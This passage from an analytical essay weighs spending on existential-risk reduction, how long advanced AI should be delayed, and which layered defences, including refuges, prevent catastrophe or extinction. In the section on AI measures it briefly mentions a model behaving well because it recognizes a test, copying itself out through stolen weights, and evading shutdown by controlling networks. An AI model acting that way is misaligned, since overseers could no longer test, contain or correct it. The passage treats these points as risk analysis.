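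Returns fall as spending rises, partly because the remaining measures are worse and partly because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Paying researchers to work more safely halves the first number, and building the observatory halves the second, so either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points. But if the observatory already exists, the risk is already down to 0.5%, and safer research removes just 0.25 points.

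The example shows that returns fall, but not that they fall steeply, because the second measure still removes half of the remaining risk. To someone whose k is a million, 0.25 points of existential risk would be worth a vast amount, so two governments could end up with similar levels of risk and still disagree strongly about whether to buy the last measure. Shulman and Thornley also graph the overlap between the two policies, but they say the graph isn't to scale and each measure's position is provisional. Their claim is a reasonable judgment, but supporting it would take estimates for particular measures.

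They admit three exceptions. A longtermist government would pay for refuges, which do little for people now alive. It would also buy protection too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test. The third exception is nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at 0.1%, which implies that only about one such war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save lives but a less efficient way to reduce existential risk.

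Suppose an official can spend the same sum on cutting the risk of nuclear war by 0.5 points or the risk of extinction from AI by 0.2 points. If one nuclear war in fifty ends in extinction, the nuclear option prevents 0.49 points of survivable catastrophe and 0.01 points of extinction. The two options are equally good when

0.49 + 0.01k = 0.2k

which gives k ≈ 2.6. At the cost-benefit value of 1.8 she should choose the nuclear option, and at a k of 10 the AI option is more than three times as good.

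Shulman and Thornley think that moving money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics would change existential risk only slightly, because a government using cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the best work on AI and pandemics. They also note that a nuclear war could make humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, or change the character of the societies that shape the future. Either effect would make the spending of a government focused on existential risk more similar to that of a government using cost-benefit analysis.

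### Moral argument, small countries and the last dollar

Shulman and Thornley also object to a strong longtermist policy on political grounds. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund more protection. They think voters would reject such a policy, and that longtermists should commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, adding whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

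When Shulman and Thornley posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, Ord disagreed with them about the role of moral argument in politics. He wrote that voters elect representatives partly to act on ideals, and that people admire leaders who persuade the public to go further than it had intended, as some did in ending slavery. He also thought that cost-benefit arguments bore voters and politicians. He denied that caring about future generations leads to unlimited demands, because someone can give future people equal weight and still believe that a government may impose only limited sacrifices on its citizens.

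Thornley replied that he objected to governments spending far more than their citizens were willing to pay, whatever arguments advocates used, but not to moral argument about future generations. He added that officials can't use the more moderate moral arguments to work out how much risk $1 billion has to remove before it is worth spending. Cost-benefit analysis can answer that question, which is a real advantage, but it does so by leaving out most of what longtermists want counted.

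In practice, the two sides recommend budgets of roughly similar size. Ord has suggested raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%. He estimated that Shulman and Thornley's proposed $400 billion is about 2% of a year's US output. Spread over ten years, that is 0.2% a year, a fifth of his long-term target.

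Ord also objected that the return of $1.60 per dollar is an average, and that a government should judge each part of a programme separately. If half of the $400 billion produced nine tenths of the benefit, that half would return about $2.90 per dollar and the other half only 32 cents, so the government should fund only the first. Thornley answered that the inputs were deliberately cautious. With the preferred inputs, the weaker half in this example would return about $4 per dollar and be well worth funding.

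The other objection is that the case holds only for a large, rich country. By Ord's rough figures, Britain has a fifth of America's population and values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same programme would be worth about 1/25 as much there. It would return about 6 cents per dollar on the cautious inputs and 80 cents on the preferred ones. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. Ord points out that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which Sunstein thinks succeeded because the United States stood to gain even by acting alone.

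A British government might not need a treaty to justify work on AI. Multiplying the break-even effect by 25 raises it to about 0.04 percentage points, so $10 billion would have to remove about 4% of Ord's risk from AI for the decade. That is much harder than removing one part in 700, but not obviously out of reach.

### Why donors face a different test

A measure passes a government's cost-benefit analysis if it saves citizens' lives for less than a few million dollars each. A charitable donor can save lives anywhere in the world, often for a few thousand dollars each. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, so on the cautious inputs the $400 billion programme costs about $80,000 per life. That is far less than the US government will spend to save a citizen's life, but a donor could save more lives with the same money by funding malaria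 nets.

Eli Lifland's comparison, which counts only people now alive, gives donors much more encouraging figures for work on existential risk:

| Cause | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (for the equivalent of a human life) |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

For AI, he assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce a 10% risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $375 each. For nuclear war, he assumed that $25 billion would remove a hundredth of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion people.

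The table is too sensitive to its assumptions to rank the causes. For pandemics, Lifland started from a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life saved. He reduced it to $1,000, partly because work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones. He meant to treat nuclear war as equally hard to prevent, but he used $25 billion as the cost of removing a hundredth of the risk, while the pandemic estimate was $250 billion. At $250 billion, preventing nuclear war costs $12,500 per life saved and ranks below global health. Readers also pointed out that many people alive today will die of other causes during the century, which reduces the benefit of preventing a late catastrophe if only people alive today count.

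Diminishing returns could also make AI a worse use of donations than global health. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that later donations do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion dollars. If so, Lifland's estimate for AI rises to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life saved, which is slightly better than global health at the low end and much worse at the high end. Todd still agreed that the US government should spend more on existential risk to protect its own citizens.

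The distinction between catastrophe and extinction can therefore decide a donor's choice without changing the government's. A donor who places a high value on future people (a high k) has a strong reason to fund work on AI risk over malaria nets, even at $37,500 per life saved, while a donor who counts only living people does not.

### How much would be the best amount

A programme that passes a cost-benefit test is better than no programme. To set the best budget, a government should keep increasing spending until the next dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

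*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much spending on prevention is justified. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, that amounts to 5% to 10% of income a year, without accounting for how effective the spending would be.

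His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. In his model, optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about a third, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

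The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the example. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's output. If spending a full year's output removes half of that risk, the country gets 30 cents of benefit for each dollar it spends. Spending 15.8% a year for a decade costs 1.58 years of output and removes two thirds of the removable risk, a benefit worth 0.4 years of output. The model appears to count a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year, because it treats the decade as a single period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, the best amount to spend in this example would be zero, and the first dollar would pay for itself only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%.

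That doesn't mean governments should spend nothing, because the result depends on Jones's guess about how much risk money can remove. The estimates in this debate are extraordinarily far apart:

| Source of the assumption | Cut in risk from $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Lifland, for AI | 0.33 points |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, average for the whole programme | 0.0025 points |
| Jones's main example, for AI | 0.0001 points |

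The assumptions cover different dangers and periods, so the comparison is rough, but those differences can't explain a roughly 3,000-fold gap. The break-even point for spending $10 billion, between 0.0009 and 0.0016 points, falls within that gap. Under Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is also barely more useful than the hundredth billion. If a few cheap and important measures remain unfunded, as Shulman and Thornley believe, a modest AI programme could easily be worthwhile even if spending several percent of output is not.

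If the government also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, Jones calculates that recommended spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5%, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%. The first 15.8% removes three times as much risk as the additional spending does. Shulman and Thornley expect this pattern of falling returns, but Jones built it into his formula, so his results aren't independent evidence for it.

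Other economists get even larger numbers by asking what complete safety would be worth. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that people would give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to reduce an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero. That is the most that perfect protection could be worth, and no government can buy it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. Someone less sure of it would use a lower estimate of the risk.

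### Current spending and who should pay

Shulman and Thornley put spending on AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year, so their $10 billion over a decade would be at least a tenfold increase. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, which is over 300 times Shulman and Thornley's yearly sum for AI. He called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley's figures support the claim that current spending is too low much better than they support Jones's number.

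The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists recent pledges of $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, for causes that include making society more resilient to AI, and up to £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Philanthropy could grow quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that donors could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If even a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would soon reach the range where Todd expects returns to fall sharply.

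Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on the chips used for AI. Another option is to give safety research more of the computing power that AI companies divide among serving customers, building stronger models and making them safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose and, within that limit, minimizes the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive while AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts, that chance falls from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic scenario, or from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The starting risks are assumptions, so the results depend on how realistic the scenarios are.

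The severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect how a fixed sacrifice should be divided, because the regulator gets as much safety as that sacrifice allows. But a regulator with a higher k would accept a larger sacrifice, and that can change who should bear it. At 11.5%, the loss is smaller if the extra computing power for safety is taken from customers, provided they can use the power that is freed once development ends. At 34.5%, customers have so little left that the loss is smaller if the extra power is taken from the development of stronger models, even though that slows AI progress.

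## How long advanced AI should be delayed

Delaying advanced AI would cost money, and if the technology would cure diseases, some people would also die waiting for it. Most of the harm would fall on people alive today, because someone born in 2100 would get the cures whether the technology arrived in 2035 or 2036. People who consider only those alive today are therefore likely to disagree with longtermists more about delay than about most other precautions.

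### What a year's delay has to achieve

An example shows how large the disagreement could be. About 62 million people, or 0.76% of humanity, die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, but might also cause a disaster on arrival. A year's delay would then mean 62 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. If the disaster would instead kill 5 billion people, the delay has to cut the risk by more than 62 million ÷ 5 billion, or about 1.2 percentage points.

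If only people alive today count, the kind of disaster changes the threshold by a factor of about 1.6. The table gives the results when future lives count too, assuming that survivors of the catastrophe recover completely.

| Who counts | Cut needed in extinction risk | Cut needed in the risk of 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.76 points | 1.2 points |
| One future generation of the same size as well | 0.38 points | 1.2 points |
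| Ten future generations as well | 0.07 points | 1.2 points |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 0.0000006 points | 1.2 points |

The last row is too low, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over a century. If advanced AI would remove that risk, each year of waiting adds about 0.03 percentage points of existential risk. A delay must therefore reduce existential risk from AI by at least that much per year to be worthwhile, regardless of how many future people are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with the other risks humanity faces while it waits, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from AI. Binder adds that selfish actors should accept even more.

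Assuming that AI would prevent every death is very generous. If it prevented only a fifth of deaths in its early years, or only a fifth of people could get the treatments, the two bars for the living would fall to 0.15 and 0.25 points. Both bars also fall if the technology is very dangerous. For example, if launching it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, half of the 62 million would, on average, have died anyway, so the bar for extinction is 0.38 points.

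An even smaller cut in extinction risk can justify a delay if we count years of life instead of deaths, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose each prevented death adds ten years of life, while extinction takes 32.5 years from the average person, as in Lewis's estimate. A year's delay then has to cut extinction risk by only about 0.23 percentage points. But if AI could also reverse aging, an 80-year-old would gain as much as a child, and the required cut would return to 0.76 points. Gains in wealth raise the required cut further. If AI made everyone's life twice as good without saving or extending any lives, a year's delay would lose one year of that improvement, and it would have to cut extinction risk by about 1.5 points to be justified.

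### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long existing people should want to wait for superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

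(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom later stressed that the 97% is the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he wasn't calling such a risk acceptable.

In the next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die that year and would have survived a launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting then removes about 2 percentage points of risk. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, which is about 2% of the population. The two amounts are about equal, so the best delay is only about eight months.

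The 2.5% annual death rate is one divided by the 40 years people have left. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most people now alive are far from old age, so in the model's first years people die at more than three times the actual rate. The last column of the table uses the actual rate in Bostrom's formula.

| Initial risk of extinction | Yearly cut in that risk | Best delay, according to Bostrom | Best delay with a 0.76% death rate |
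|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 25 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The figures in the last column are too high, especially for the long delays, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correct figures are somewhere between the two columns. Even so, the difference between eight months and nearly eleven years is large enough to undermine the impression that existing people should nearly always want to hurry.

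In the model, the longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate pace. In the fourth row, safety improves too slowly for waiting to be worth it, so on Bostrom's figures people should launch at once despite a 50% chance that everyone dies. If safety improves very quickly, the wait should also be short, because the work is soon done.

In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay is longer for people who are reluctant to gamble with their lives. It is also longer for people who discount future years of life, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. A medical breakthrough before superintelligence could make waiting much less harmful. He estimates that if deaths from aging fell by 90%, people would lose less by waiting fifty years than they would now by waiting ten. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable,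 so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a model with two phases. Before anyone has built the system, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months and slower progress afterwards. He often finds it best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes to speed up beforehand to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should not fix the launch date in advance, but launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

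All of these models treat extinction as a large number of deaths. Bostrom says that the risk of extinction can be replaced by the expected share of people killed, so a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the same arithmetic as the 97% figure, killing 97% of people would be worth it if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think gambling with everyone's life is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same.

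### Whether leaving out the future is reasonable

Bostrom doesn't claim his analysis settles when to launch. He leaves the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, for later work, but says existential risk becomes a central concern on that view. He cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk.

Even a small concern for future generations changes his results. The reader who objected to the 97% figure also reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to eleven years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they had launched at the best time for themselves. The method is crude because it starts from the size of the sacrifice instead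 of the safety gained. But it shows that existing people could gain extra safety by giving up a small share of their life expectancy, if AI would extend lives as much as the model assumes.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out much of what existing people want, including for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favors an earlier launch. His reply addresses the point about children better than the point about the end of the world, which he said belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

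Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this perspective was a bad basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. He also denied that governments think this way, since they plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years and regulate the climate decades ahead. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life.

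Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave their successors large debts. He thinks "benefit existing citizens" describes how governments act less badly than "benefit all possible future people equally". He is probably right, but his comparison leaves out the view most governments seem to hold, that future people matter, but less than current citizens. By the figures in the first table, a government that cared about one future generation as much as the present one would halve the threshold for extinction risk.

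Others questioned whether superintelligence and death are the only options. Ordinary medical research might extend people's lives, which would make waiting less harmful. A badly aligned or badly controlled AI might also leave people in a condition worse than death, which would make launching more dangerous. Bostrom agrees that progress in life extension would justify a slower pace, though he thinks that progress has been slow so far.

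The paper bears out a worry that MacAskill raised four years earlier in his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He warned that people persuaded to care about AI because it might kill them may then learn that safe AI could give them extraordinarily long and happy lives, decide that the danger is small by comparison, and start pushing for speed. MacAskill said this view was already common in Silicon Valley. The reasoning is older still. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists concern for present people as a reason to go faster. Appeals to self-interest can therefore win support for safety research from people who later oppose a long delay.

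### Growth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers AI that makes people richer rather than longer-lived. He asks how long a society should run such a technology if it carries the same risk of extinction every year. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Another year of AI is worth the risk if the extra consumption is worth more than the expected loss of life. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 1% × v, so society should stop when v reaches 10. Jones starts v at 6. As people get richer, v rises because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they would lose more by dying.

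How fast v rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume about 55 times as much and have run a one in three risk of extinction. Under a more cautious but still standard assumption, v reaches 10 after about four and a half years, when people consume 57% more and the total risk of extinction is about 4%.

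In Jones's model, the distinction between extinction and catastrophe changes how long society should run AI. If the yearly 1% risk were of a disaster that killed half of humanity, society should stop when v reaches 20, rather than 10 as for extinction. On the more cautious assumption, it would then run AI for 11 years instead of four and a half. If the risk is extinction and counting future generations doubles the initial value of survival from 6 to 12, v starts above the stopping point of 10, so society shouldn't run AI at all on either assumption.

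Bostrom notes, however, that the total risk Jones's society should accept rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Even people who see little value in becoming richer may accept a risk of death now for a good chance of avoiding death later.

Jones's main example doesn't allow for AI becoming safer while society waits, a possibility that Houlden (2024) adds in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to a correction in August 2025, the code behind the table of best pauses contained an error, and with the corrected code a pause is best in some of the cases. Small changes in these models can reverse their results, so they are more useful for identifying what the answer depends on than for choosing a date.

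### What the calls to slow down depend on

The longest proposed delays are the most clearly tied to extinction risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on developing advanced AI because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations. At an initial risk of 99%, the recommended delay in Bostrom's table is about 16 years if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, 36 years if it cuts the risk by a hundredth each year, and permanent if it makes no progress.

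Bostrom also mentions people who would stop AI indefinitely over a 1 in 10 chance of annihilation. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula favors launching at once, and with the actual death rate it suggests waiting at most about five years. To justify an indefinite stop, these people would also have to care about future generations, doubt that AI would bring such large benefits, or expect safety research to go badly.

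Calls for a slowdown in 2026 include the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and one by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, for an "extra year or two". In the illustration at the start, a delay of one or two years would have to cut extinction risk by 0.76 to 1.5 percentage points, or the risk of 5 billion deaths by 1.2 to 2.5 points, to be justified. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would need the delay to remove only about a tenth of that risk. Either danger can therefore justify a short slowdown. Company pauses after incidents respond to much smaller harms.

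People who think the risk is low can't reach the same conclusion so easily. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if a one-year delay eliminated that risk, the reduction would fall short of the 0.76 percentage points needed to offset the delay's harm to people now alive. If ten future generations also counted, the delay would need to remove less than a fifth of the risk. For someone who accepts that forecast, whether to delay at all could depend on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes.

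In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and accuses both Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for it in recent papers. Yet Amodei's delay of a year or two is about as long as many of the pauses Bostrom recommends once the system exists. Much of the disagreement is about whether to hurry to build the system, and whether anyone would really pause once it was built.

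Opponents of a pause point to the people who would die waiting for advanced AI. One reader of Bostrom's paper accused people in the AI safety community of avoiding the subject of these deaths, which would affect their own parents and families. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later, when a pause would help more. It might move the work to less careful developers or to the military. Computer hardware might keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

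Two of his concerns should especially trouble longtermists. A worldwide ban might require enough surveillance and control to lead to a totalitarian regime, and a temporary pause might become a permanent refusal to build superintelligence. Either could deprive humanity of much of its future without killing anyone. Someone who wants a long delay because extinction would be so much worse than other disasters has to weigh these permanent losses too.

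Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause alone. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. In the illustration, a three-month delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points, or the risk of 5 billion deaths by about 0.3.

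## Which measures prevent both outcomes and which only one

A disaster has to get past several defences before it kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, group these defences into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience keeps some people alive, and able to rebuild, if a global catastrophe happens anyway. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is then

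p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the disaster starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, either by killing everybody or by preventing long-term recovery.

In an invented example, c is 20%, g is 25% and e is 10%, so p is 0.5%. Halving any one of c, g and e reduces p to 0.25%, but the effect on the number of deaths depends heavily on which one is halved. The table uses assumed death tolls of 10 million for a contained disaster, 4 billion for a global catastrophe with survivors, and 8 billion for extinction.

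| Change | Chance of a global catastrophe with survivors | Chance of extinction | Deaths avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Halve c (prevention) | 2.25% | 0.25% | 111 million |
| Halve g (response) | 2.25% | 0.25% | 110 million |
| Halve e (resilience) | 4.75% | 0.25% | 10 million |

Halving e saves few lives because it only turns some extinctions into catastrophes that still kill 4 billion people. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore be willing to pay about eleven times as much to halve c as to halve e. A longtermist with a loss ratio k of 1,000 would value the two almost equally and choose whichever was cheaper.

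Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking how often we could halve each number with the money available. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. When a large asteroid hits, the damage is global at once, so g is close to 100% and money does more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. Other things being equal, they expect a large budget to do best when spread over all three layers, since the cheap improvements in any one layer run out, but a small budget may do best in a single layer.

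### Seven measures against AI disasters

The table sorts seven measures by the layer where they mainly work and by how much they could plausibly reduce each risk. The sizes of these reductions are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Main layer | Effect on survivable catastrophes | Effect on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Prevention | Moderate | Large |
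| Testing before release | Prevention | Large | Large |
| Securing model weights | Prevention | Large | Large |
| Screening DNA orders | Prevention | Large | Small |
| Emergency shutdown capacity | Response | Moderate | Moderate, if people act in time |
| Resilient food and power supplies | Response and resilience | Large | Moderate |
| Refuges | Resilience | Almost none | Moderate for pandemics, small for AI takeover |

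Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Their work bears most directly on takeover, the kind of AI disaster most likely to be final. It also prevents takeover attempts that kill many people and then fail. It does less to prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully follows instructions may follow a terrorist's, unless its developers have also trained it to refuse.

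Testing can catch a model that could help someone design a pathogen or operate without human control, so it is one of the better candidates for reducing both risks. But it works only if the developer acts on a bad result, and a capable model might behave well because it recognizes the test. Testing before release also comes too late if the danger arises while the developer is using the model internally.

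A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Keeping them secure protects against theft and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Chin lists model security among the measures against intentional harm, alongside identity checks on customers. The measures against unintentional harm are better accountability and studies of what caused earlier failures. Weight security covers more of the risk than its place on Chin's list suggests, because it would also help against a takeover that no customer wanted, where identity checks would do little.

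Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request for known dangerous sequences. This closes one route to an engineered pandemic, whether a person places the order with an AI system's help or the system places it itself. But few pandemics would kill everyone. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought engineered pathogens were about 80 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction. If screening reduced both risks in proportion, then for anyone whose k was below about 80, most of its value would come from preventing survivable catastrophes.

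Emergency shutdown capacity means being able to disconnect or cut power to the computers running a dangerous system. It could contain an AI-run cyberattack or an early takeover attempt, but it can't recall a pathogen once someone has released it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise making sure that a disaster can't disable the planned response to it, as a power cut would if the plans for it were kept on a computer. A shutdown order that travels over a network the AI system controls would have the same flaw. If the system has already copied itself to computers in other countries, shutting down one data centre may achieve nothing.

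The response layer is better developed for pandemics. RAND recommends sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to detect diseases that spread widely before anyone has symptoms, and pressurized shelters and fully enclosed suits to protect people from a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. It also recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for vital workers, who would keep food, water and electricity available to everyone else.

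Food and power supplies that withstand a shock save lives in almost any large disaster, including one that starts with a cyberattack on the grid. They also reduce existential risk, because they can prevent a collapse from which survivors never recover. They would not protect people from AI systems that had taken control of the supplies.

On these judgments, testing, security for model weights and resilient supplies appeal to people with very different values of k. DNA screening mainly guards against survivable catastrophe. Alignment research is aimed more at existential risk, though anyone who thinks a takeover reasonably likely has a strong reason to fund it even if they count only living people. Refuges most clearly reduce only one of the risks.

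### Who would pay for refuges

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) argues that refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of catastrophe and let them rebuild, if the refuges were isolated enough and self-sufficient. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that as few as 100 people in a permanently occupied refuge would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival.

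A refuge is a poor investment if we count only its benefits to people now alive. Suppose it would save 1,000 Americans and has a 1% chance of being needed this decade. On average it would save ten lives, worth $70 million at the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use. A longtermist would value it more because it might also preserve humanity's whole future.

Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good", one that does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-term prospects. Governments could still fund refuges under their proposal to count what citizens would willingly pay for future generations. If each of 330 million Americans would pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

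Counting moral commitments this way has some precedent. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. A standard objection is that people who care about the benefits to others also care about the costs to others, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that the two don't cancel out for refuges built now, because future generations would benefit without having to pay.

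The $5 is an illustration, however, and a survey might not give a reliable figure. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, one preliminary question shifted people's answers about extinction, and answers about what they would pay for refuges might shift just as easily.

It is also unclear how much the money would buy. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, treats a refuge as decisive only if a catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when those outside could not. If these have chances of 5%, 50% and 2%, for example, the refuge makes the decisive difference in only 1 case in 2,000.

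Beckstead thinks the last condition is the hardest to meet, because many people already live in something like a refuge. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, American nuclear submarines can carry more than 100 people and stay underwater for over 90 days, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology. A pandemic would have to miss the refuge but reach nearly all of these groups. If it missed the uncontacted peoples, humanity would survive, although Beckstead concedes that they might be less likely to rebuild an industrial society.

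He sees more promise in a refuge after a social collapse, when scattered survivors might have food and skills but no way to organize. A refuge would have people, supplies and coordination in one place. But he suspects that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and work on scaling up food production in a crisis would do more to prevent a permanent collapse.

Mirror bacteria may be an exception to his doubts. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. According to *The Four Pillars*, a single mirror organism might infect people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and spread worldwide within months. Living somewhere remote would then not protect anyone for long, and even a submarine crew would eventually have to surface. *Last Line of Defense* proposes shelters with several air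 filters in a row that together would let through about one particle in 100 trillion. The shelters' designer still believes that most effort at this early stage should go into preventing anyone from making the organisms.

If these shelters were cheap, they might not be a purely longtermist good. *A Mirror Bio Shelter Might Cost as Little as $10,000* describes an inflatable model with two rooms and an airlock, but warns that parts of its analysis may be entirely wrong. With each life valued at $7 million, a $10,000 shelter for four people would pass a cost-benefit test if it had more than about a 1 in 2,800 chance of saving them. They would also need enough food to last until they could leave, which could be harder to provide than the shelter if the bacteria were killing crops.

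### Whether survivors can hide

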